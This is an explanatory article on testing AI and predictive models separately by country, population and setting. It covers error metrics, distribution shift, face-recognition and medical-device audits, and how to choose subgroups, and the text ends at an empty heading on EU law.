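# Testing AI models across populations and countries, and correcting the decisions they got wrong

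## What testing a model context by context means

Testing an AI model context by context means measuring its performance separately in each setting where people use it, instead of relying on one average score. A context can be a country, a language, an institution, a device or a population, or a combination of these, such as patients whom a rural clinic scans on an older machine. A subgroup is a set of people or cases that share a stated characteristic, such as women over 70. Researchers use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for reporting results separately by context or subgroup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends it in *Measure*, a part of its AI risk guidance now due for revision, and lists race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region as possible breakdowns.

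Testing context by context applies to predictive models, which estimate a probability or assign a category to inform decisions in medicine, welfare, credit and policing. It also applies to general-purpose models that answer questions or transcribe speech. Either kind of model can do well on average but fail often for one group of people, and the average will barely show this.

### Predictions and decisions

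A model's prediction is separate from the action an institution takes on it. For example, the ADNEX model estimates, before an operation, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. To decide which surgery to perform, the hospital also needs a decision threshold, a probability at or above which it acts, in this case by choosing advanced over conservative surgery.

A commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one that a malignant tumour warrants. Clinicians from different countries gave them thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). A woman with a predicted risk of 20% would therefore have advanced surgery under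 some of these thresholds and conservative surgery under others.

So when a patient turns out to have had the wrong operation, the estimate or the threshold may have been wrong. Both may also have been right, since the outcome still happens to about eight in a hundred patients whose risk is correctly estimated at 8%.

### The metrics

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom turn out to have the disease, and flags everyone whose score reaches its threshold.

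| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The model wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its false positive rate, the share of actual negatives it flags, is 10%. It misses 20 of the 100 sick patients, so its false negative rate, the share of actual positives it misses, is 20%. It gets 890 of all 1,000 cases right, so its accuracy is 89%. Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare, because a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate here while missing every sick patient.

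Both error rates depend on the threshold, because lowering it catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones. Two other metrics evaluate the scores without a threshold. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the cases scored at 30% turn out to be positive.

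A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. But no patient would then score above 1%, so none would qualify for advanced surgery at any threshold the clinicians had proposed.

A performance gap is the difference in a stated metric between two subgroups or contexts. The metric has to be stated because a model can have the same AUC at two hospitals but very different false positive rates.

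### What an average leaves out

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroups' accuracies, in which each subgroup counts in proportion to its share of the test cases. Take a model that serves three countries. Country A supplies 90% of the cases and the model is right on 95% of them. B supplies 8%, at 85% accuracy, and C supplies 2%, at 60%. Then:

overall accuracy = (0.90 × 95%) + (0.08 × 85%) + (0.02 × 60%) = 85.5% + 6.8% + 1.2% = 93.5%

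If accuracy in C fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, the overall score would drop by 0.2 points to 93.3%. If accuracy in A rose by one point at the same time, the overall score would instead rise to 94.2%, and a developer watching only that number would record an improvement. Counting errors can also mislead, because in 10,000 cases the original model makes 450 mistakes in A, 120 in B and only 80 in C, although a person in C is eight times as likely as a person in A to get a wrong result.

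The same arithmetic works for the false positive rate, except that the weights are each subgroup's share of the actual negatives. It does not work for AUC, because AUC also compares positive cases from one subgroup with negative cases from another.

Because the weights come from the test set, the score depends on who is in it. With equal numbers of cases from A, B and C, the same model would score 80%. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, raise this among several objections to aggregate scores. They also object that BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks used to compare language models, gives a sports task as much influence on its overall score as a causal reasoning task. They want developers to publish breakdowns and the result on every test case, so that outsiders can compute other breakdowns. By one count they cite, only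 4% of papers at leading AI venues report their results that fully. They concede that annotating cases takes work and that splitting data into small groups can produce spurious gaps.

### Where the practice came from

Testing a model context by context comes partly from medical statistics, where researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on patients from the population that supplied its data, from external validation, which tests it on data from a place or period not used to build it. External validation often revealed problems. The Wells score, a checklist for estimating the risk of a deep-vein clot, was developed using data from outpatients in secondary care. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes how it failed to rule out clots adequately among patients in primary care. A well-known model of coronary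 heart disease overestimated risk when others tried it elsewhere, and *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that the size of the error varied substantially between settings.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) collects larger examples. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that fall arose because the outside patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. A model of death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had a pooled AUC of 0.77, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.63 to 0.87. Its calibration was far less stable, and actual deaths in a new setting might be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

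A model can also become less accurate over time, just as it can when moved to a new place. At the start of the 2000s, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland, where 4.1% of patients died. A decade later it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years, so anyone who monitored only AUC would have missed the growing overestimate. The statisticians conclude from cases like these that one good external result shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time, and that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it.

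The practice reached a wide public through an audit of face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They first examined two existing sets of test faces and found that 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin. So they built their own, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels, on a six-point scale that the study then collapsed into "darker" and "lighter". The tests took place in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

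| Subgroup | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's 6.3% is the weighted average of the four figures above it. The same four error rates would give an overall error of about 2.2% on the mix of people in IJB-A, one of the older test sets, where darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the faces. Breaking the results down by sex and skin type together also mattered, because Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women combines one group with few errors and another with a great many.

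All three companies released new versions within about seven months, and errors on darker-skinned women fell the most. Later audits still found gaps between groups. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), Qiu, Albiero and colleagues ran Microsoft's and Amazon's products on portraits of the same parliamentarians and found both about 96% right on darker-skinned women. But they suspected that the companies had in effect trained on these portraits, which had been available for years. On a separate collection of police-style photographs, both products still did worst on African-American women. Amazon's was right on 92.9% of them, compared with 99.5% of white men. *Saving Face* (2020) found larger gaps at Clarifai, whose gender classifier no one had publicly audited before.

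Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) ran the widest geographical test in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, using photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. Microsoft's product was right on 98.2% of the unaltered photographs, but on only 88% of the women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, who supplied just 369 of the faces. Face++ was right on 61% of those women and 99.8% of the men from the same places. About six years after the first audit, the improvement had not carried over to women from countries missing from the original test set.

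IBM stopped making face-analysis software and Microsoft announced the retirement of gender classification, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded. The group no longer distributes the original portraits, many of which European data-protection law now covers.

### Backtracking, in two senses

Backtracking covers both tracing a detected failure to its cause and tracing that cause to the decisions it has already affected.

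The parliamentarians' portraits illustrate the first. Poor photography might have caused the gap, since the African parliaments' portraits tended to be of lower quality. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which matched the European ones in resolution and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's product got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits wrong and made no other mistakes, so photography could not be the whole explanation. They left open whether skin tone itself explained the errors or was associated with face shapes and styles of self-presentation that were rare in the training data.

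*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested that by changing the skin tone of a face and keeping every other feature the same. The change had minimal effect on the classification. Follow-up work that Qiu and colleagues summarise points instead to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup. A vendor that relied on the table of errors alone and adjusted its software for skin tone would probably have corrected for the wrong feature.

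The second job is to correct decisions that have already harmed people. Police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him. Face recognition compares two images to judge whether they show the same person. This is a different task from guessing someone's sex, so good results on one are no evidence about the other. Better software might spare the next person, but it would do nothing about an arrest that had already happened. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should include mechanisms for redress, but that their study did not focus on these.

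The work has five steps: choose the contexts, measure performance in each, explain any gap, correct the model, and reopen the decisions. An early omission is hard to fix later. Nobody can measure a gap for a population missing from the test data, as the cricketers showed. A gap measured on only a few cases may be due to chance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities. NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits on performance and to say what correction should follow when a system goes outside them.

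The explanation matters most for the last step, because it determines which cases need another look. If one hospital's scanner has sent distorted images to a model since March, the cases to review are those of patients scanned on that machine since then. If the training data left out a population, which is a form of distribution shift (any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use), the review may have to include everyone from that population whom the model has scored. An organised review of this kind, called a look-back, has to consider the institution's threshold for acting as well as the model's error. Suppose the model scored a woman's tumour at 15% when the right figure was 30%. A hospital that performs advanced surgery at 10% would have performed it with either score, but a hospital that acts at 20% would have given her the wrong operation because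 of the error.

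## How a model that works on average fails in particular places

A model learns from cases collected in particular places. A new place can differ in its population, how a disease presents, its equipment or how its staff work. Each difference produces its own pattern of errors, which some metrics don't detect at all. Several differences often occur together, so the examples below rarely have only one cause.

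### Too few training examples

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the training cases. A group that supplies 2% of the cases has little influence on that total, so an adjustment that slightly helps everyone else can reduce it even while badly hurting the group. Small samples also give noisier estimates. Suppose 30% of people with a certain set of symptoms have a disease. An estimate from 10,000 of them will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate, but an estimate from 100 can be nine points off. As a result, the model has a higher error rate for the small group, and usually a lower AUC.

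*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) describes chest X-ray models trained on image sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients. The models did worse on whichever sex was scarce, and a 25% share still reduced performance compared with a balanced set.

Commercial face recognition shows a similar pattern. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, found that most algorithms wrongly matched East Asian faces unusually often, but that some algorithms developed in China rarely did. They had not seen the training data and treated the developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces were in it. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of its face recognition tests, still lists under-representation in training as a possible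 cause of false matches. Language models have the same difficulty with the many languages in which little text exists.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Even a model with unlimited training data can perform differently from one group to another, because the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four ways this happens. The last two columns of the table describe the best possible model that is not given a person's group.

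| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Calibrated in each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of cases | The chance of the outcome, given the inputs | Yes | Not in general |
| Label | How common the outcome is | What cases with and without the outcome look like | No | Yes |
| Outcome | The chance of the outcome, given the inputs | The mix of cases | No | Not in general |
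| Presentation | What cases with and without the outcome look like | How common the outcome is | No | Not in general |

Adding each person's group to the model's inputs restores calibration in the last three rows and makes no difference in the first. It does not equalise the error rates in any of them, and under label shift it creates a gap between rates that were equal. A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence that a model was badly built.

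### Covariate shift: a different mix of cases

A hypothetical model sorts patients into three levels of risk, and its risk estimate for each level is exactly right everywhere. A general practice and a specialist clinic each use it on 1,000 patients and flag everyone whose estimated risk is 20% or above.

| Predicted risk | General practice: patients | of whom sick | Specialist clinic: patients | of whom sick |
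|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 400 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 400 | 240 |

The model misses 40 of the practice's 100 sick patients, a false negative rate of 40%, but only 10 of the clinic's 330, or 3%. However, it flags 72% of healthy patients at the clinic and only 16% at the practice. The model is perfectly calibrated in both places, and the whole difference comes from the mix of patients each one sees.

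AUC also changes with the mix of patients. This accounts for part of the fall in AUC that Van Calster and colleagues found in cardiovascular models, and that part is not evidence that the models misjudged the link between risk factors and disease.

Real models are not exactly right for every kind of patient, and covariate shift can expose their errors. A model built mostly on data from 50-year-olds has to extrapolate when a clinic full of 85-year-olds adopts it. It is then poorly calibrated for the kinds of patients who were rare in training, even though the biology has not changed.

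### Label shift: a more or less common outcome

Under label shift the disease looks the same everywhere but is more common in some places. The false positive and false negative rates stay put. What changes is the share of flags that are correct, known as the positive predictive value:

share of flags correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

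Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model correctly identifies, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease.

Differences in prevalence between hospitals can be enormous. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used images from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Here is what would happen to a model that catches 80% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy ones:

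| Prevalence | Sick and flagged, per 10,000 | Healthy and flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Mount Sinai) | 2,720 | 660 | 80% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1.2% (NIH) | 96 | 988 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

A doctor at Mount Sinai would learn to trust the flags, and a doctor at the NIH would learn to ignore them.

The predicted probabilities also go wrong, and AUC does not measure this error. If a model learned its probabilities where one patient in ten was sick, and a hospital uses it where one in a hundred is, the odds implied by every score are eleven times too high. A score of 50% should be about 8%.

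### Outcome shift: the same inputs mean something else

People with identical measurements can face different risks if their groups differ in something the model does not measure. For example, *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts* (2019) estimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a 60-year-old male smoker without diabetes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a total cholesterol of 5 mmol/L. The risk was 11% in Andean Latin America and 30% in central Asia. A model given only those inputs would have to assign both men the same risk.

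Liu, Hong and colleagues (2004) applied the Framingham model, built on residents of one Massachusetts town, to a large Chinese cohort. Among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risk, the model put the rate of coronary heart disease at about 20%, but about 3% developed it. The model still ranked the men almost as well as one built on the Chinese data, so a test of AUC alone would have missed the poor calibration that made the model unfit for deciding whom to treat. Adjusting it to local disease rates corrected most of the error. The WHO group later made this kind of adjustment for 21 regions, and in 2025 cardiologists adapted the European model SCORE2 to Asia-Pacific countries in a similar way.

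### Presentation shift: the same condition looks different

Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look brown or purple on dark skin. A model that relies on redness will miss it there, however common the disease is. This failure shows up as a lower AUC or a higher false negative rate in one group when the groups have the same prevalence.

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin on diagnosis, age and sex, which largely rules out covariate and label shift. Three algorithms that classify lesions as benign or malignant had AUCs of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.61 on the lightest skin, and 0.57, 0.55 and 0.50 on the darkest. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Further training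 on the new photographs closed the gap, so a shortage of examples was probably part of the cause.

A model that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still leave patients with unequal care. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) gave doctors advice from a skin-disease model with similar accuracy across skin tones. Both specialists and general practitioners diagnosed more accurately with the advice, but the general practitioners improved more on light skin, so the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points.

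### Instruments that measure some people worse

Errors in a measuring device carry over to any model that uses its readings. A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the ratio of red to infrared light that gets through. Manufacturers use readings from volunteers to set the percentage that each ratio corresponds to. Melanin also absorbs light, so if few of the volunteers had dark skin, the estimate can be too high for patients who do.

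Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood samples that hospital staff had drawn from an artery within ten minutes of each reading. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which seem safe, they counted how often the true figure was below 88%, which is dangerously low. At the University of Michigan, this happened in 11.7% of these readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a larger set of hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%.

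Many hospital models that predict deterioration take the oximeter reading as an input. If the reading is 94% but the patient's true level is 87%, such a model will tend to underestimate the danger. This is outcome shift, as described above, because the same reading means something different in the two groups.

This error is unusually hard to detect. If the hospital also uses oximeter readings to record who was short of oxygen, it will count the missed patient as healthy and the model's prediction as correct. Breaking the results down by race would then show no gap. Pfohl and colleagues point out that errors like this cannot be found in the recorded data without outside knowledge of how the recording went wrong. Here, the arterial samples provided that knowledge. The same problem arises whenever the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, as with a US care-management algorithm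 that predicted cost instead of illness.

Regulators have been slow to demand better evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test at least ten people, including at least two people or 15% of the group, whichever was more, with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed raising the minimum to 150 people whose measured skin tones span a range.

### Shortcuts

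A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. In the pneumonia study, for example, an X-ray from Mount Sinai was far more likely to show pneumonia than one from the NIH, so a model could score well just by identifying where the image came from.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Across images from two hospitals, ranking each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital, in Indiana.

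To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both training hospitals or ten times as common at one. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the training hospitals. When they differed tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose but its score in Indiana did not. The shortcut therefore improved the model's results in internal testing, and external validation was needed to detect it.

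Medical images contain many other shortcuts. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (AUC 0.63). Knees presumably contain no such information, and the networks were picking up differences between sites, machines and populations. If the networks had been predicting a plausible disease, an AUC of 0.73 might have been mistaken for a real finding.

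### One threshold for everyone

Face recognition software converts each photograph to a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two photographs. If the score reaches a threshold, the software counts the pair as a match. Almost every operator uses a single threshold for all comparisons. If pairs of different people from one country tend to score higher than such pairs from another, the same threshold produces more false matches for the first country. The false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the software counts as matches, is face recognition's version of the false positive rate.

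Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million official photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, they were highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times as high for women as for men. A few of the algorithms that search whole databases showed no detectable gap, so large gaps can be avoided.

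Rates of false negatives, or missed matches, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern depended on how the photographs were taken. In American police mugshots, which have standard lighting and poses, Black people had the lowest rate. In photographs taken more hastily at border crossings, false negatives were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST now lists underexposure of dark skin as one way a camera can create such a gap.

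Academic studies often set each group's threshold to give the same false positive rate and then compared only the misses. This hid the larger problem, the difference in false positive rates between groups that a fixed threshold creates.

The gap persists in recent tests. Grother's 2026 slides, *Face Recognition*, show results for an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics, with one threshold intended to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, photographs of two different Poles matched about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 3,700 for two Indians, one in 2,600 for two Mexicans, one in 1,600 for two Vietnamese and one in 1,550 for two Ghanaians. A Pole and a Ghanaian matched about once in a million comparisons or less often. If police compared a young man's photograph with those of 10,000 other men his age from his own country, they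 could expect 0.4 false matches for a Pole and more than six for a Ghanaian. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the best algorithms had changed in NIST's newest results but gaps between groups remained.

British tests show how results change when an operator moves the threshold. British police ran 252,798 searches of stored photographs in 2024, according to POST, Parliament's science office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs. In the table below, "Correct matches" is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned somebody when the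 person searched for was not in it.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The difference between white volunteers and the others at 0.80 is too large to be due to chance, but its exact ratio is unreliable because the margin of error on the 0.04% is as large as the figure itself. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software correctly matched 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. None of these five settings removed both the gap in false positives and the gap in correct matches.

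A false positive can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is already in the database. Who is at risk also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory kept the same software and threshold but reweighted the searches to match arrest records, the figures became 9% and 29%.

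Police chiefs at one point raised the threshold to reduce the bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained of getting fewer potential suspects and had the decision reversed. According to police documents quoted in the article, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14% when the threshold was raised. The police were also using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company had reached version 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

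In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* that forces could adopt a new algorithm from 2027, which it described as "without bias". Any such verdict depends on the threshold set for declaring a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) evaluates software that checks passers-by against a watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, the laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50. The verdict at 55 is based on only three volunteers with false alerts, even with a watchlist ten times as long. None of the three was white, but three cases are too few to show whether false alert rates differ by ethnicity.

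### Working conditions

In the same live test, the recognition rate also depended on where the equipment stood. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 93% of the volunteers on the watchlist on one July day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another in Oxford Street. That range was slightly wider than the one between demographic groups and, unlike it, was statistically significant.

Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, had matched specialists in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken, so pupils stayed small and pictures came out dim. The model was designed to reject poor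 images, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 it received in the first six months.

After a rejection, the protocol sent the patient to a specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some patients would have lost a day's work to make the journey. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and during one screening session a two-hour outage halved the number of patients the clinic could see.

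Accuracy on graded images leaves out the images a model rejects. A model that rejects 21% of the images nurses take and grades 90% of the rest correctly gives a correct answer for only 71% of all the images. Reporting the rejection rate separately for each clinic would show the problem.

Later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) ran the system at nine Thai primary care sites with 7,651 patients. It caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. In India, where clinics have used it on a large scale, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that it caught 97% of severe cases in a sample of 4,537 patients.

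## Choosing the contexts, groups and test cases

A test can find the failures described above only if it covers the places, groups and working conditions where they occur. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices this involves, with face recognition and related software as its main example.

### The use and the contexts

Test designers start with the model's purpose, because it determines which errors matter. Suppose a company uses face recognition to unlock its doors. A false positive lets in a stranger, which harms the employer, while a false negative shuts out an employee, who may be unable to work and may feel singled out. A test that measured only false positives would not detect the harm to employees, even if everyone shut out belonged to the same group.

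The designers also have to decide how much the result should prove. They can run an exploratory test to look for possible gaps, or a confirmatory test, in which they state a hypothesis in advance and try to rule out every other explanation for the difference they find. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because ruling out the alternatives is so hard. For instance, NIST found that face recognition missed more matches among Asian people than among Black or white people, but the time between the paired photographs also differed between these groups, which might have caused the gap.

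Some tests, such as a look-back, concern particular people whom a system has already judged. These tests require records from the system's actual use.

Testers next need to list the contexts: countries, institutions, equipment and working conditions. Crossing these with groups of people soon gives more combinations than a test can cover. Ten countries, two sexes, five age bands and four skin tones make 400 combinations, so a test set of 20,000 cases would average only 50 per combination. In practice, testers concentrate on a few groups, often ones that are already disadvantaged. Barocas and colleagues still want results for combinations such as darker-skinned women.

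### Categories that don't travel

American researchers usually break results down by race and sex. French public bodies rarely record race, so a tester in France may have to use nationality or place of birth. Those categories put the French-born grandchildren of immigrants in the same group as other French-born citizens.

In India, tests often omit caste, a ranked identity that people inherit at birth. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. Their list of groups that a model might treat unfairly includes Dalits, who face the worst treatment under the caste system and make up about 17% of the population, and the indigenous Adivasis, who make up 8%. The list also covers religion, sex, disability, class, ethnicity, gender identity and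 sexual orientation. BBQ, a widely used bias test for language models, covers nine characteristics, including race and religion, but not caste. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias notes that Indian testers have had to adapt BBQ heavily or write their own tests.

The same variable can also mean different things in different places, even within a country. One interviewee told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but "if rural, you're the richest in town."

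Skin tone raises similar problems. The six-point scale used in the audit of face-analysis software originally classified skin by its sensitivity to ultraviolet light, and many interviewees said nobody had calibrated such scales on the full range of Indian skin. Skin tone is also a weaker guide to social group in India than in the United States. One supplier of face recognition to police in eight Indian states tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. These interviews and examples are good evidence about which groups to test, but they don't measure how large the gaps are.

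A category can be too broad even where it makes sense. In the face recognition results described earlier, photographs of two Vietnamese men were falsely matched more than twice as often as photographs of two Indian men. A single "Asian" category would have averaged the two rates. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Movva and colleagues that the broad racial categories common in health data may understate gaps.

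### When nobody recorded the group

Feeney and colleagues examined six public collections of heart ultrasound scans, which researchers use to build diagnostic models. Three of the collections had no information on race, and one of those also had none on age or sex. For a fourth, the team checked the hospital's records and found that most of the patients previously listed as "Other" were Asian or had no recorded race.

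That fourth collection contains 599 scans graded for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Of these, 505 came from white patients and 27 from Black patients. The team tested a published model on three subsets, each with only four or five scans from Black patients. Its accuracy, averaged over the three grades of disease, was 74% for white patients and 63% for Black patients, but the uncertainty range for the second figure ran from 0% to 100%, so the test could not show whether the model worked for Black patients.

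Sometimes the group label exists but is wrong. Interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that male heads of household often answer surveys on behalf of women, and that these answers are recorded as the women's own. Some women also took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives because they expected a credit model to score them lower. A lender that used those records to compare men with women would count the women's repayments as men's. Other people are missing from the data altogether. In 2021 about half of Indians had no internet access, and most of those were women, rural people and Adivasis.

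If the group is missing, testers can ask people directly, but often they have no way to contact them. American analysts who lack data on race commonly estimate it from surname and address instead:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ (group's share of people with that surname) × (share of the group that lives in that area)

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 70% to group B, and that 4% of A but 1% of B live in a certain district. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.30 × 4% = 1.2% for A and 0.70 × 1% = 0.7% for B. A person with that surname who lives in that district therefore has a 63% chance (1.2 ÷ 1.9) of belonging to A. The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

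Errors in the estimates tend to hide part of a gap. Take two equally large groups, for which a model's true error rates are 20% and 10%, and a proxy that puts 80% of each group in the right category. Then:

apparent error rate for A = (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 18%

apparent error rate for B = (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 12%

A ten-point gap looks like a six-point gap if the people the proxy misclassifies are typical of their group. If they aren't, the proxy can exaggerate the gap instead. For example, the proxy may be best at identifying people in segregated neighbourhoods, where the model may do especially badly.

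The method also depends on local conditions. In India, surnames often reveal caste or religion, but postal codes are less informative than in American cities because slums and expensive houses often stand side by side.

Inferring someone's race or gender also raises an ethical objection, because it imposes a label that the person might reject. A dataset that records who belongs to a vulnerable group can also endanger the group's members. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may not want such a test, however useful its results, and they leave open who should decide.

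### What EU law requires and allows

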